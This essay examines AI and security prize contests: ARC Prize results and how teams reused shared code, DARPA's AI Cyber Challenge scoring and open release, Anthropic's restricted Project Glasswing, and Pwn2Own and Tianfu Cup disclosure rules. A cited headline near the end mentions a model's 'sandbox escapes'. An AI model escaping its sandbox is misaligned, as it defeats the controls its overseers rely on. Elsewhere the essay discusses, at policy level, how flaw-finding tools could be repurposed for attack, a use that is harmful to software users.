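Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track in 2026, and three other teams also passed 85%. Tufa Labs came second on that track and won ARC-AGI-3, with Chen second. The organisers paid out nearly $1 million, about $450,000 of it to Chen. A $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. Faisal reports that the four teams above 85% on ARC-AGI-2 shared a $150,000 bonus. The terms seem to have changed, because ARC Prize had promised $200,000 to the first team to pass 85% in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a page from just before the launch.

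The rise from 24% to 91% took one year. Contestants had the same four chips and twelve hours in both contests, so extra hardware at test time explains none of it. Prize money may explain some of it, since first prize on ARC-AGI-2 went from $25,000 to as much as $425,000 and the number of teams rose almost sixfold. But the number of teams may also have grown because 2026 had a second track and AI coding agents had made it far easier to enter, as OpenAI saw in Parameter Golf.

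Some of the effort was redirected from other work. In 2024 ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had shifted priorities to work on the puzzles. The organisers count this as a success, since their first goal is to attract researchers.

### What later contestants took from earlier ones

In the clearest case of reuse, the 2025 winner reused work by the 2024 winner, the ARChitects. The ARChitects had written each grid out as text and trained a language model on many puzzles. For every hidden puzzle, their program trained the model a little more on that puzzle's examples, a technique called test-time training. It then searched for likely answers, dropping any partial answer whose probability fell below a cut-off. To choose among the remaining answers, it showed the model the same puzzle turned or mirrored and multiplied the probabilities each answer received. If the model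 gives answer A a probability of 60% in the original view and 10% in the mirrored one, and gives answer B 40% and 30%, A's product is 6% and B's is 12%. The program submits B, which has a reasonable probability in both views.

NVARC, the 2025 winner, kept this design. Its two members, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, used a newer, smaller base model and trained it on a very large number of machine-made puzzles. The ARChitects (2025), who had invented and published the design, spent the first half of that contest trying to improve it, then switched to another type of model and came second with 16.53%.

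NVARC's code then became a starting point for others. Nguyen and Trinh measured the released program at 28.96% on the semi-private set. They raised this to 33.06%, averaged over five runs, with further training on real puzzles and better use of the four chips. They also built 12,000 new rules and nearly 96,000 puzzles from them, but no version trained on these did any better. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, combined NVARC with a program of their own that contains no neural network, and scored 31.53%. Luck could account for much of the gain, because Nguyen and Trinh found that repeated runs of the same NVARC-based system typically differ by about two points.

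People also carried methods from one team to another. Jack Cole of MindsAI advised Tufa Labs on the entry that won a trial contest on early ARC-AGI-3 games in August 2025 with a score of 12.58%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. Tufa Labs published the code for that entry too.

In 2026 the organisers added two prizes midway through the ARC-AGI-3 contest for the best open entries so far, much as Netflix had paid for yearly publication. When announcing the first, they told newcomers that the fastest way to start was to copy a template or an existing entry (ARC Prize, 2026). The second- and third-place entries in that round had both started from the same official template. Tufa Labs took first place with a program called The Duck. Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment suggests that early disclosure would put some contestants off, but Tufa Labs still won the final contest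 after its rivals had had four months to study The Duck.

### How much came from outside the contest

The line of work from the ARChitects through NVARC seems to have stalled at around a third of the puzzles. The systems that passed 85% were a different kind. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that reached 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard.

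Frieder's system runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a large open-weight model, inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. On ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the agent work separately. Each writes a program to turn the first grid of a pair into the second and tests it on the examples. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. On ARC-AGI-3, an agent makes a few moves at a time to test a guess about the game. It records confirmed rules, failed guesses and reusable code in files, which it can still read after its earlier moves have dropped out of the model's working memory.

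The hard part was fitting the model into the available memory. It has more than 100 billion parameters, which would take over 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the four chips have 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder stored most of the parameters in three bits each and removed others entirely. Some could be removed because each layer of the model contains 512 small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Nguyen and Trinh, who worked with the same model, kept the 296 experts per layer that mattered most for puzzles and for writing code. This and a more compact storage format left room for 3.6 times as much text in memory, so more attempts could run at once.

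These systems all ran on the same chips for twelve hours, so their scores on the semi-private puzzles roughly show how much each component added.

| System | Base model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, as released | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 28.96% |
| NVARC, improved by Nguyen and Trinh | The same | 33.06% |
| Nguyen and Trinh | Qwen3.8-27B | 44.03% |
| Nguyen and Trinh | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 56.67% |
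| Frieder | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 87.22% |

Better base models, which Alibaba made for general use, account for much of the climb from 33% to 57%. The base model did not change over the last 30 points, which came from the agent software, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from which of its own attempts succeed) and faster ways of running the model. Codex came from outside the contest, but contestants did the rest. Nguyen and Trinh got a similar but smaller gain with Qwen3.8-27B. Their first version scored 26.81%, and most of the improvement to 44.03% came from how they organised the attempts. ARC Prize had measured the unmodified model at 42.4% with no time limit, so in that case contest engineering mainly recovered performance lost to the budget.

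Tufa Labs gives outsiders more credit. It reported that The Duck improved because the base models got better and the model could see the board as a picture, and that tools its engineers built by hand made the model play worse.

The base models may also have benefited from the contest's public puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles written as bare numbers, the model's reasoning referred to the numbers by their correct ARC colours, which it had not been given, so the public puzzles were probably in its training data. If Alibaba's models were trained on them too, part of what looks like an outside contribution came from the contest's own shared data.

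Some of the progress needed no outside model. The top paper prize in 2025 went to a paper on a network with only 7 million parameters, which was trained from scratch on puzzles and scored about 8%. In 2026, a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the leaderboard. That is higher than the 2025 winning score, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles.

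### How far open systems trail closed ones

ARC Prize scores closed models on the semi-private set, with no limit on compute. The open systems below had to run offline, and their final scores come from the private set. The last three scores for closed models come from the ARC Prize results page.

| Date | Closed model on ARC-AGI-2 | Best offline contest system |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% (o3) | 2.5% |
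| December 2025 | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 24.03% |
| 9 June 2026 | 89.2% (Claude Fable 5) | |
| 9 July 2026 | 92.5% (GPT-5.6) | |
| 2 November 2026 | | 91.25% |
| 17 November 2026 | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | |

In early November, Chen's program reached a level that GPT-5.6 had passed less than four months earlier. The gap at the 85% mark could be somewhat longer, because another closed model may have reached that mark before Claude Fable 5. It could also be shorter, because November was only the deadline and the leading teams may have had working systems weeks earlier. In December 2025, closed models cost far more per puzzle, at $2.20 for Opus 4.5 against 20 cents for NVARC. The best result at that time, 54%, came from software that the start-up Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro, at about $30 a puzzle.

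The comparison is harder on ARC-AGI-3, where scores depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for that model in early September, at a cost of $26,000, using the standard software that the organisers run with every company's model. Tufa Labs scored higher, 72.56% on one chip, but contestants could write their own software, so the fair comparison is with closed models that were not limited to the standard software either. With an adapter from its maker that carries the model's reasoning from one move to the next, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November, compared with 70.3% on the standard setup. The earlier GPT-6 is listed on the results page at 99.95% on 2 September, two months before the contest closed, evidently also with an adapter.

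Independent developers reached high scores even sooner, at least on the public games. In August NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent software had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Puget, a member of the winning 2025 team, co-wrote the post. Zeng and colleagues had reported 99% with other Claude models in July. Scores on public games are weaker evidence of ability than scores on hidden ones.

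This outside work also makes it harder to credit the release rule for the sharing. *Kepler* (2026), another ARC-AGI-3 agent, openly adopts mechanisms that two earlier projects had released. Poetiq published its software even though its entry was not eligible for prize money. A popular benchmark can evidently lead to a good deal of sharing by itself, as happened on the Netflix forum. The rule probably makes the most difference to teams like MindsAI, which have something valuable and would otherwise keep it to themselves.

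XTX Markets, a trading firm, set up the $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize in 2023. The main award, $5 million, is reserved for the first publicly shared model to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Closed models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025 but did not qualify. Smaller prizes go to the best offline programs in a series of Kaggle contests, on condition that the winners publish. The Numina group won the first contest in 2024 by solving 29 of 50 hidden problems. It released its model and a large collection of worked solutions, which other developers then used for training. An NVIDIA team won the second in 2025, starting from Alibaba's open models and solving 34 of 50 problems from a harder set, and also released its training data. The team included Ivan Sorokin, who won the ARC Prize months later. As at the ARC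 Prize, the winners combined other developers' open models with their own data and training methods, and released the data and methods to the public.

### Should release be unconditional?

ARC Prize's contest pages for 2025 and 2026 contain no safety criterion. The jury for the 2025 paper prize scored papers on accuracy, universality, progress, theory, completeness and novelty. In 2025 the organisers listed alignment among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 would require, but the score depends only on levels completed and moves used. The organisers may withhold or add awards at their discretion, so they could refuse to pay for a dangerous entry, but its code would already be public by then.

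The objection to such a rule follows from Bostrom's argument about speed, since the contest exists to bring AGI sooner. The requirement to publish before scoring adds another problem, because the code is public before the organisers know how well it works or what else it can do. The jury for the paper prize also gives extra credit for "universality", meaning that a method should carry over to other problems. This favours general-purpose techniques, whose later uses are the hardest to foresee.

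The puzzles are harmless, and a program that only recolours grids would be too, but the 2026 winners had to learn how to make a large open-weight model work for hours without supervision on a few modest chips. That skill is useful to a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company. It is equally useful to someone whose account OpenAI or Anthropic would have closed, because a company can refuse requests only on its own servers. The offline rule exists to protect the hidden puzzles, but it also steers contestants towards this kind of system.

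The organisers answer that the alternative to open progress is progress inside a few companies. The dates above support them in one respect, because closed models were months ahead throughout 2026. The contest therefore did not determine how fast the frontier advanced, and keeping the winning entries secret would have left the strongest abilities inside the companies that already had them. The base models were also free to download. Open code has made the results easy to check. Case and Danger add that cheap methods people can read and verify are good for security and work against the concentration of power.

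These are good reasons for publishing most entries, but they don't require publishing every entry before anyone has looked at it. An entry that adds 30 points to a free model's score on the same hardware increases what outsiders can do, at least on puzzles, and nobody has measured how much of the increase carries over to other work. The AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, also requires open release, but its entries are tools for finding and repairing security flaws, which benefit defenders much more directly.

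A review would add little delay. In 2026 almost five weeks passed between the deadline for entries and the announcement of results. Teams could hand their code to the organisers before seeing their scores, which would still prevent a winner from backing out. The organisers could then have specialists test the leading entries during those weeks and publish the entries with the results. For a puzzle-solving agent, the obvious test is whether the changes that raised its score also make the underlying model better at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers.

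## The AI Cyber Challenge: paying for repair and releasing the tools

DARPA, which had revived speech recognition research with common tests, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 for programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. Finalists had to publish their programs, much as the ARC Prize requires. For safety, DARPA also made a repair worth far more points than a discovery, because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws but only defenders need to repair them.

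*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the contest using the finalists' code and the official database of results. Several of the researchers had built competing systems or helped to run the contest, so they had excellent access but were not neutral. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models.

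The organisers took real open-source programs, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and planted 63 flaws in private copies. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that those flaws could not have been in any language model's training data. Some tasks covered a whole program, and others covered only a recent change to one.

### Scoring one entry

| Submission | Points |
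|---|---|
| Proof of a flaw (an input that makes the program crash or misbehave) | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that removes the flaw and leaves the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Correct judgment on whether a security alert is genuine | 0.5 to 1 |
| Report linking the submissions that concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The first three kinds of submission lose value steadily, down to half at the deadline:

points = full value × (0.5 + time left / (2 × time allowed))

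A report that correctly links a proof to its patch adds half of their combined points, and correct links to an alert add more. If any link is wrong, the team loses those points instead.

Suppose a system has 12 hours to search a program. After three hours it proves that a flaw exists, which earns 2 × (0.5 + 9/24) = 1.75 points. After six hours it submits a working patch, which earns 6 × (0.5 + 6/24) = 4.5 points. Linking the two adds (1.75 + 4.5) / 2, or about 3.1 points. The total is about 9.4 points, more than five times what the system would have earned for proving the flaw alone. If the patch had repaired a different flaw, the false link would have subtracted 3.1 points instead, leaving a total of about 3.1.

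The organisers then multiplied the score for each task by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. In the false-link example, two of the three submissions are accurate, so the team loses another 1%. A system that was wrong half the time would lose only 6%. The organisers wanted to leave room for experiment, but a volunteer who has to read the reports would probably consider 6% much too small a penalty for getting half of them wrong.

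The results show how much the weighting mattered. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned 70.1 points for proofs, more than any team except the winner, Team Atlanta. But a fault in its patch-submission software limited it to 14.2 points for repair, and it finished sixth. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, scored 392.8 points in total, only a fifth of them for proofs.

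The ranking is weaker evidence of which methods worked best, because much of Team Atlanta's lead came in the later stages, after the second- and third-place systems had stopped working. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary automated testing, with no language model, could find 34 of the 63 flaws under laboratory conditions. They estimate that a system applying standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

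### An earlier contest that rewarded attack

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, held from 2014 to 2016, was also a contest between fully automatic systems, which had to attack their opponents' programs as well as defend their own. DARPA limited the danger by using programs made for the contest that ran on an unusual operating system. As a result, neither the attacks nor the repairs were of much direct use elsewhere. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the report by the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, describes the earlier contest as a proof of concept and the later one as an attempt at practical impact.

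DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used real software and removed the reward for attack. To prove a flaw, a team only had to show that the program misbehaved. Teams earned nothing for turning a crash into a way to control a computer, which can be the harder part of an attack, so they had no reason to work on it.

### What the systems found and repaired

The figures below combine all teams' results. They come from DARPA (2025), which published the semifinal counts with its scoring guide, and from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

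| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |

The contest alone does not account for the rise, because language models improved during that year, the finalists had more money, and the organisers changed the tasks. In the final, a patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful submission cost about $152. That figure covers computing and language models but not the $14 million that DARPA had given the seven teams to develop their systems.

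The true number of working patches may be lower than 43. The organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs of the same flaw and tested the program's normal functions. A patch can pass these tests and still be wrong, for example by cutting a process short instead of removing the fault that made it run forever. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proofs of the contest's flaws and asked it for repairs. Experts rejected 20 of the 53 patches that passed automated checks. The contest's checks were stricter because they used proofs from all the teams, but Zhang and colleagues still recommend that future contests test whether a patch is really correct.

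In addition to the planted flaws, the systems in the final found new ones in real software. DARPA initially counted 18 of these, along with 11 patches. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives a later count of 27 issues, and independent engineers reproduced all of them before anyone reported them. Not all 27 were security flaws. The developers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect any type of error, so they do not treat such an error as a vulnerability. Other developers had already fixed the problem.

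### The condition attached to the money

DARPA (2024) let finalists accept prizes and compete in the final only if they agreed to publish their systems afterwards. The licence had to be approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Unlike MindsAI in the 2024 ARC Prize, teams therefore had to accept the condition before they knew how valuable their methods would be. Each finalist received $2 million to develop its system, and the top three won a further $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

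All seven teams published their systems, four of them on the day DARPA announced the results. The sums were large enough to pay for the work, unlike the Royal Society of Arts' prizes, and the teams could still sell services built on their systems. DARPA also offered to help them commercialise the systems. Trail of Bits, the security company that placed second, released a version of its system that runs on a laptop (*Buttercup is now open-source!*, 2025). The official archive also includes the contest's tasks and infrastructure.

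An approved open-source licence cannot exclude any group of users or any purpose. DARPA could have asked for a licence that allowed only defensive use, although criminals would have ignored it. A more practical alternative was to release the tools in stages, starting with the people who maintain important software. DARPA chose to release them to the public immediately because it wanted them to spread quickly.

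It also added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that built their technology into software used in critical infrastructure. Like the American refrigerator prize, where most of the money depended on sales, these prizes rewarded use. But they equaled less than 5% of the roughly $29.5 million in the main prizes, which rewarded performance in the contest.

### What the scoring could not control

Although extra points for patches changed what the teams built, anyone who downloads a system can still run the part that finds flaws without the part that repairs them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people could adapt the designs for attack, but argue that defenders benefit more because they can find and repair flaws before attackers use them. This advantage depends on how soon defenders start using the tools. A patch generator also doesn't help software that nobody maintains, which attackers can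 still search for flaws.

The release was less dangerous than publishing a complete attack tool would have been. The contest had not paid anyone to build the later stages of an attack, and the systems relied heavily on commercial language models. Only one team used an open-source model it had fine-tuned. The published code was not enough on its own, because suppliers of commercial models can refuse users. However, a user could substitute an open-weight model, and those have improved since 2025.

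The emphasis on repair also addressed a problem for the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that curl stopped offering rewards for reported flaws after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, criticised Google for sending them valid reports without patches. A system built to score well in the contest would send proof of the flaw together with a proposed repair.

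### Who used the systems afterwards

More than half a year after the release, Chin and colleagues found all seven systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had designed them for cloud services that closed after the final. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Four teams had published a version or instructions for running their system locally, but nobody could easily combine the best flaw-finder from one system with the best repair tool from another. All seven teams had also separately built much the same supporting software, which DARPA could have supplied to all of them.

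Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, wrote a common framework, also called OSS-CRS, to solve these problems. They moved Atlantis onto it and found ten new bugs in eight projects, three of them serious. In April 2026 the framework joined the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that helps maintainers. Woeste reports what three of the teams had found in other people's software after the contest:

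| Team | Flaws found | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing Brain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 confirmed, 36 patched |
| Team Atlanta | 25 in 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 in and around the Linux kernel, 10 elsewhere | Not stated |

This is good evidence that the systems are useful but weak evidence that their use has spread, because in each case the people running the system had helped build it. Maintainers received the results without having to adopt the tool, which may suit them better, since few volunteers want to operate such a complicated program. But this arrangement leaves the capability with a small group of specialists, and open release was supposed to spread it further.

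People also still have to check the repairs. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that when the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand, 20–40% were wrong even though they had passed every automated test. A maintainer who accepts such a patch may believe a flaw is fixed when it is not.

Neither Chin and colleagues nor Woeste mentions any attack carried out with one of the seven systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because attackers rarely reveal which tools they use. The systems were hard to run, which must have discouraged attackers as well as maintainers. OSS-CRS removes some of that difficulty for both groups. It also makes the parts separable, so a flaw-finder is easier to use without the repair tool.

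### Project Glasswing: selected defenders first

On 7 April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available. The company considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft and eight other launch partners, and to more than 40 further organisations, so that they could search for flaws in important software. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credit for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

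Anthropic restricted access because it expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to repair as many flaws as possible before then. This is a form of staged disclosure, applied to a whole ability instead of a single flaw. It can work only if the chosen organisations use the head start to make repairs.

The first results, in an update of 22 May also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), showed that repair was much slower than discovery. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some of the other reports were only a few weeks old, and Anthropic may have missed unannounced repairs. But several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly.

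Organisations that employ engineers to fix their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Anthropic also reported that business customers had used one of its less capable, publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The head start was therefore most useful to organisations that already had staff to use it.

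By November the gap in open-source software had grown. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. This comparison is too harsh. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. Many of the others may never have reached a maintainer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Even measured against only the 6,000 reviewed flaws, though, the recorded fixes amount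 to less than 4%.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This does not show that anyone misused the model, because the attackers could have found those flaws themselves or learned of them from the published repairs.

Restricted release also makes the developer's claims hard for outsiders to check. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic cites outside tests, including a report from the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Anthropic also has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret. But Schneier's complaint about evidence is still reasonable, because Zhang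 and colleagues could examine the AI Cyber Challenge flaw by flaw, while VulnCheck had to rely largely on Anthropic's own record.

The sponsors of both projects paid generously for finding flaws and writing patches, but set aside only about 4–5% of the money for getting the results into working software. Neither an open licence nor a list of approved partners gives volunteers more time to check patches. Paying reviewers might have done more for security than further improving the tools' ability to find flaws.

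### How frontier models overtook the contest systems

In early 2026 members of Team Atlanta, the winning team, gave newer coding agents the contest's 63 planted flaws. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best of these general-purpose agents correctly repaired about 45, compared with 33 for the 2025 version of Claude Code that Zhang and colleagues had tested. The seven specialised contest systems together had patched 43. The comparison with the contest favours the agents because the researchers gave them a proof of each flaw, which the contest systems had to find. However, people checked the agents' patches by hand.

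Progress in finding flaws was at least as fast. Anthropic says that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. It attributes Mythos Preview's security skills to the model's general ability to write and reason about code. Companies were already improving their models at programming for commercial reasons, so the AI Cyber Challenge probably did little to speed up the arrival of AI that finds flaws. It may have had more influence on how people use those models. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models still make things up and behave unpredictably, so the contest's methods for combining them with conventional testing remain useful.

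The published systems can also improve as new models appear, because users can connect stronger models to them. According to Georgia Tech, Atlantis now runs on everyday machines and can work alongside newer coding agents. The companies that supply the models therefore now have more control over the risk than DARPA does. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its fixed list of Glasswing partners with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. A month later it released Mythos 5.2, which it says is even better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

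## Hacking contests: who is told first, and how long the public waits

Hacking contests pay people to break into products such as phones, browsers and cars through flaws that the makers do not know about. These flaws are called zero-days because the maker has had no time to repair them. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to take control of a device. Anyone with a working exploit can attack other people's devices until the maker issues a repair and the owners install it, so it matters who receives the exploit first. At Pwn2Own, which began in Canada, the organiser receives it and tells the maker. The rules for Chinese contests such as the Tianfu Cup require contestants to report serious flaws to the police.

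### Pwn2Own and coordinated disclosure

Dragos Ruiu, who founded a security conference in Vancouver, started Pwn2Own there in 2007 to challenge the popular belief that Apple's computers were far safer than others. According to Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own*, the organiser's history of the contest, the only prizes at first were the laptops being hacked. On the opening day the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, offered $10,000 for each flaw used. The initiative now runs three contests a year. In May 2025 the Berlin contest paid $1,078,750 for 28 flaws, seven of them in AI software.

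Under the Zero Day Initiative's rules for its January 2026 contest in Tokyo, a single entry can win up to $500,000 for remotely taking over a Tesla's Autopilot computer. Every target runs the latest, fully patched software. Contestants get three attempts of ten minutes each, and the first to break into a target wins its prize. The winner must immediately hand over the working exploit and a paper explaining every flaw it uses. The organiser then informs the makers, while spectators learn that somebody can break into the device but not how.

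This is an example of coordinated disclosure, the most established form of staged disclosure. The maker is told of the flaw privately and prepares a repair, and the details become public once the repair is ready or an agreed period ends. The Tokyo rules set no date for publication, but 90 days is a common waiting period in the industry. A deadline puts pressure on makers who might otherwise leave a flaw alone. DIGITALEUROPE (2019), a trade association for technology companies, objected to a proposed regulation that would have given them 90 days to produce a remedy. It argued that fixed deadlines make repairs less reliable, and that flaws in hardware often require several companies to work together. Its members had an interest in opposing the deadline because they would have had to meet it, but chips do take longer to fix than websites.

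### The Chinese teams leave

Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative told Insurance Journal (2025) that Chinese companies won Pwn2Own's overall title at every contest from its introduction in 2016 until they stopped taking part. A team from Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, won the title in 2017. That year the company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, criticised Chinese researchers for competing abroad. According to Threatpost, he argued that flaws can "no longer be used" once they are public, and that the researchers and their knowledge should "stay in China". No Chinese team competed at Pwn2Own in 2018.

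A Chinese government notice of June 2018, translated in CSET's *Notice on Regulating the Promotion of Cybersecurity Competitions*, forbids contestants to give foreigners information about flaws that may endanger China's national security or the public interest. It also requires people who work on major state or military security projects to report to the police if they enter a foreign contest. These rules are narrower than the ban on foreign contests that many accounts describe. In practice they could still exclude most serious entries, because a Pwn2Own winner has to give a foreign company a working exploit. The notice cannot fully explain Chinese teams' absence from foreign contests, since they had already stayed away from Pwn2Own that spring. Trend Micro says that they were no longer allowed to take part, so officials had presumably given an earlier instruction.

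| Spring Pwn2Own | Flaws bought | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21 | $460,000 |
| 2017 | 51 | $833,000 |
| 2018 | 12 | $267,000 |
| 2019 | 19 | $545,000 |

The fall after 2017 was steep partly because 2017, an anniversary year, was unusually busy. Makers learned of nine fewer flaws through the contest in 2018 than in 2016, and only two fewer in 2019. The targets also changed from year to year, so these numbers are only a rough guide to what the makers lost.

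The notice also covers contests inside China. Contestants who find flaws that may endanger national security or the public interest must promptly report them to the police and other departments. The maker should also be told, but the notice sets no deadline. Nobody may publish the technical details without authorisation.

### The iPhone exploit of November 2018

The first Tianfu Cup took place that November, with more than $1 million in prizes, although the notice had told organisers not to attract contestants with large sums. Qixun Zhao, a researcher at Qihoo 360, won $200,000 for an exploit that took control of a fully updated iPhone through its web browser.

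In 2019 Google found a small group of hacked websites that used zero-days to install spying software on iPhones. Schneier explains in *Massive iPhone Hack Targets Uyghurs* that visiting one of the sites was enough to infect a phone. Apple had fixed the flaws by 7 February 2019. It called the attack narrowly focused, which is consistent with Google's account if the sites' visitors were mainly Uyghurs, a persecuted Muslim minority in China.

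It is well established that Zhao demonstrated the exploit and that attackers used it before the repair, because both Google and Apple documented the attacks. Apple confirmed that the attacks began just after the contest and lasted about two months, according to MIT Technology Review's *How China turned a prize-winning iPhone hack against the Uyghurs* (2021). The claim that the Chinese government obtained the exploit from the contest and gave it to hackers is less certain and remains an inference. The magazine cites American officials who traced the exploit to the Tianfu Cup, and Google had noticed strong similarities between the attackers' exploit and Zhao's. Zhao denied any involvement and claimed not to remember who received the code after the contest. He also suggested that the attackers had used it only after the repair came out, which the evidence from Google and Apple contradicts.

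Leaked files attributed to i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, lend some support to the inference. In one chat, employees discussed a request to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, concluded that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The chat suggests that contractors expected the ministry to have such flaws, but it is not direct evidence about the iPhone exploit. Lawfare reports only two known cases in which attackers used a flaw soon after its disclosure at a contest or conference: the iPhone exploit and an attack on pro-democracy groups in Hong Kong. There may be more, because victims of spying often do not discover it.

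### The 2021 reporting rule

China introduced a wider reporting rule in 2021. Companies that supply network products must report a flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of detecting it, according to the law firm Garrigues. If a repair takes 60 days from detection, the ministry knows about the flaw for at least 58 days while users are unprotected. The article quoted in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* only encourages people to report flaws to the maker, although press reports often say that individual researchers have the same duty as companies.

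The ministry seems to take the rule seriously. According to the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), it suspended a partnership with the technology company Alibaba for six months, apparently because Alibaba had not promptly reported a serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software.

Western researchers believe that Chinese spies use these reports. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, states that the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, exploits flaws submitted to the government. A later Atlantic Council study found that the government shares them with state-sponsored hackers, according to The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'*. China's foreign ministry replied to such criticism that the rules aim to prevent leaks and explicitly support telling makers, including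 foreign ones. Both accounts can be true, because a company can tell the maker about a flaw while the government uses the report for its own purposes.

Western intelligence agencies also keep flaws secret so they can use them. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools allegedly stolen from the US National Security Agency. But Childs says the agency does not force the Zero Day Initiative to report flaws to it.

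### The Tianfu Cup in 2026

At the 2021 Tianfu Cup, contestants broke into 13 of 16 targets and won $1.88 million, according to The Record's *Windows 10, iOS 15, Ubuntu, Chrome fall at China's Tianfu hacking contest* (2021). The contest then paused for a year, returned in 2023 with mostly Chinese products as targets, and paused again. It came back on 29 and 30 January 2026, a week after Pwn2Own's Tokyo contest. China's Ministry of Public Security now runs it, according to SecurityWeek's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*. The organisers blocked foreign visitors from the website and removed public material, though researchers had already saved the list of targets.

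A less reliable account, VPN Central's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy*, says that the targets included the iPhone 17, Windows 11 and software for running AI models, such as Ollama, and that the contest had a new track for AI agents that hunt for flaws. It puts the total prize money at 1 million yuan (about $140,000), less than a third of the top prize for one entry in Tokyo. It also says that the makers were not told and that only the state now has the flaws, but it bases this on the 2021 rule and the lack of published results.

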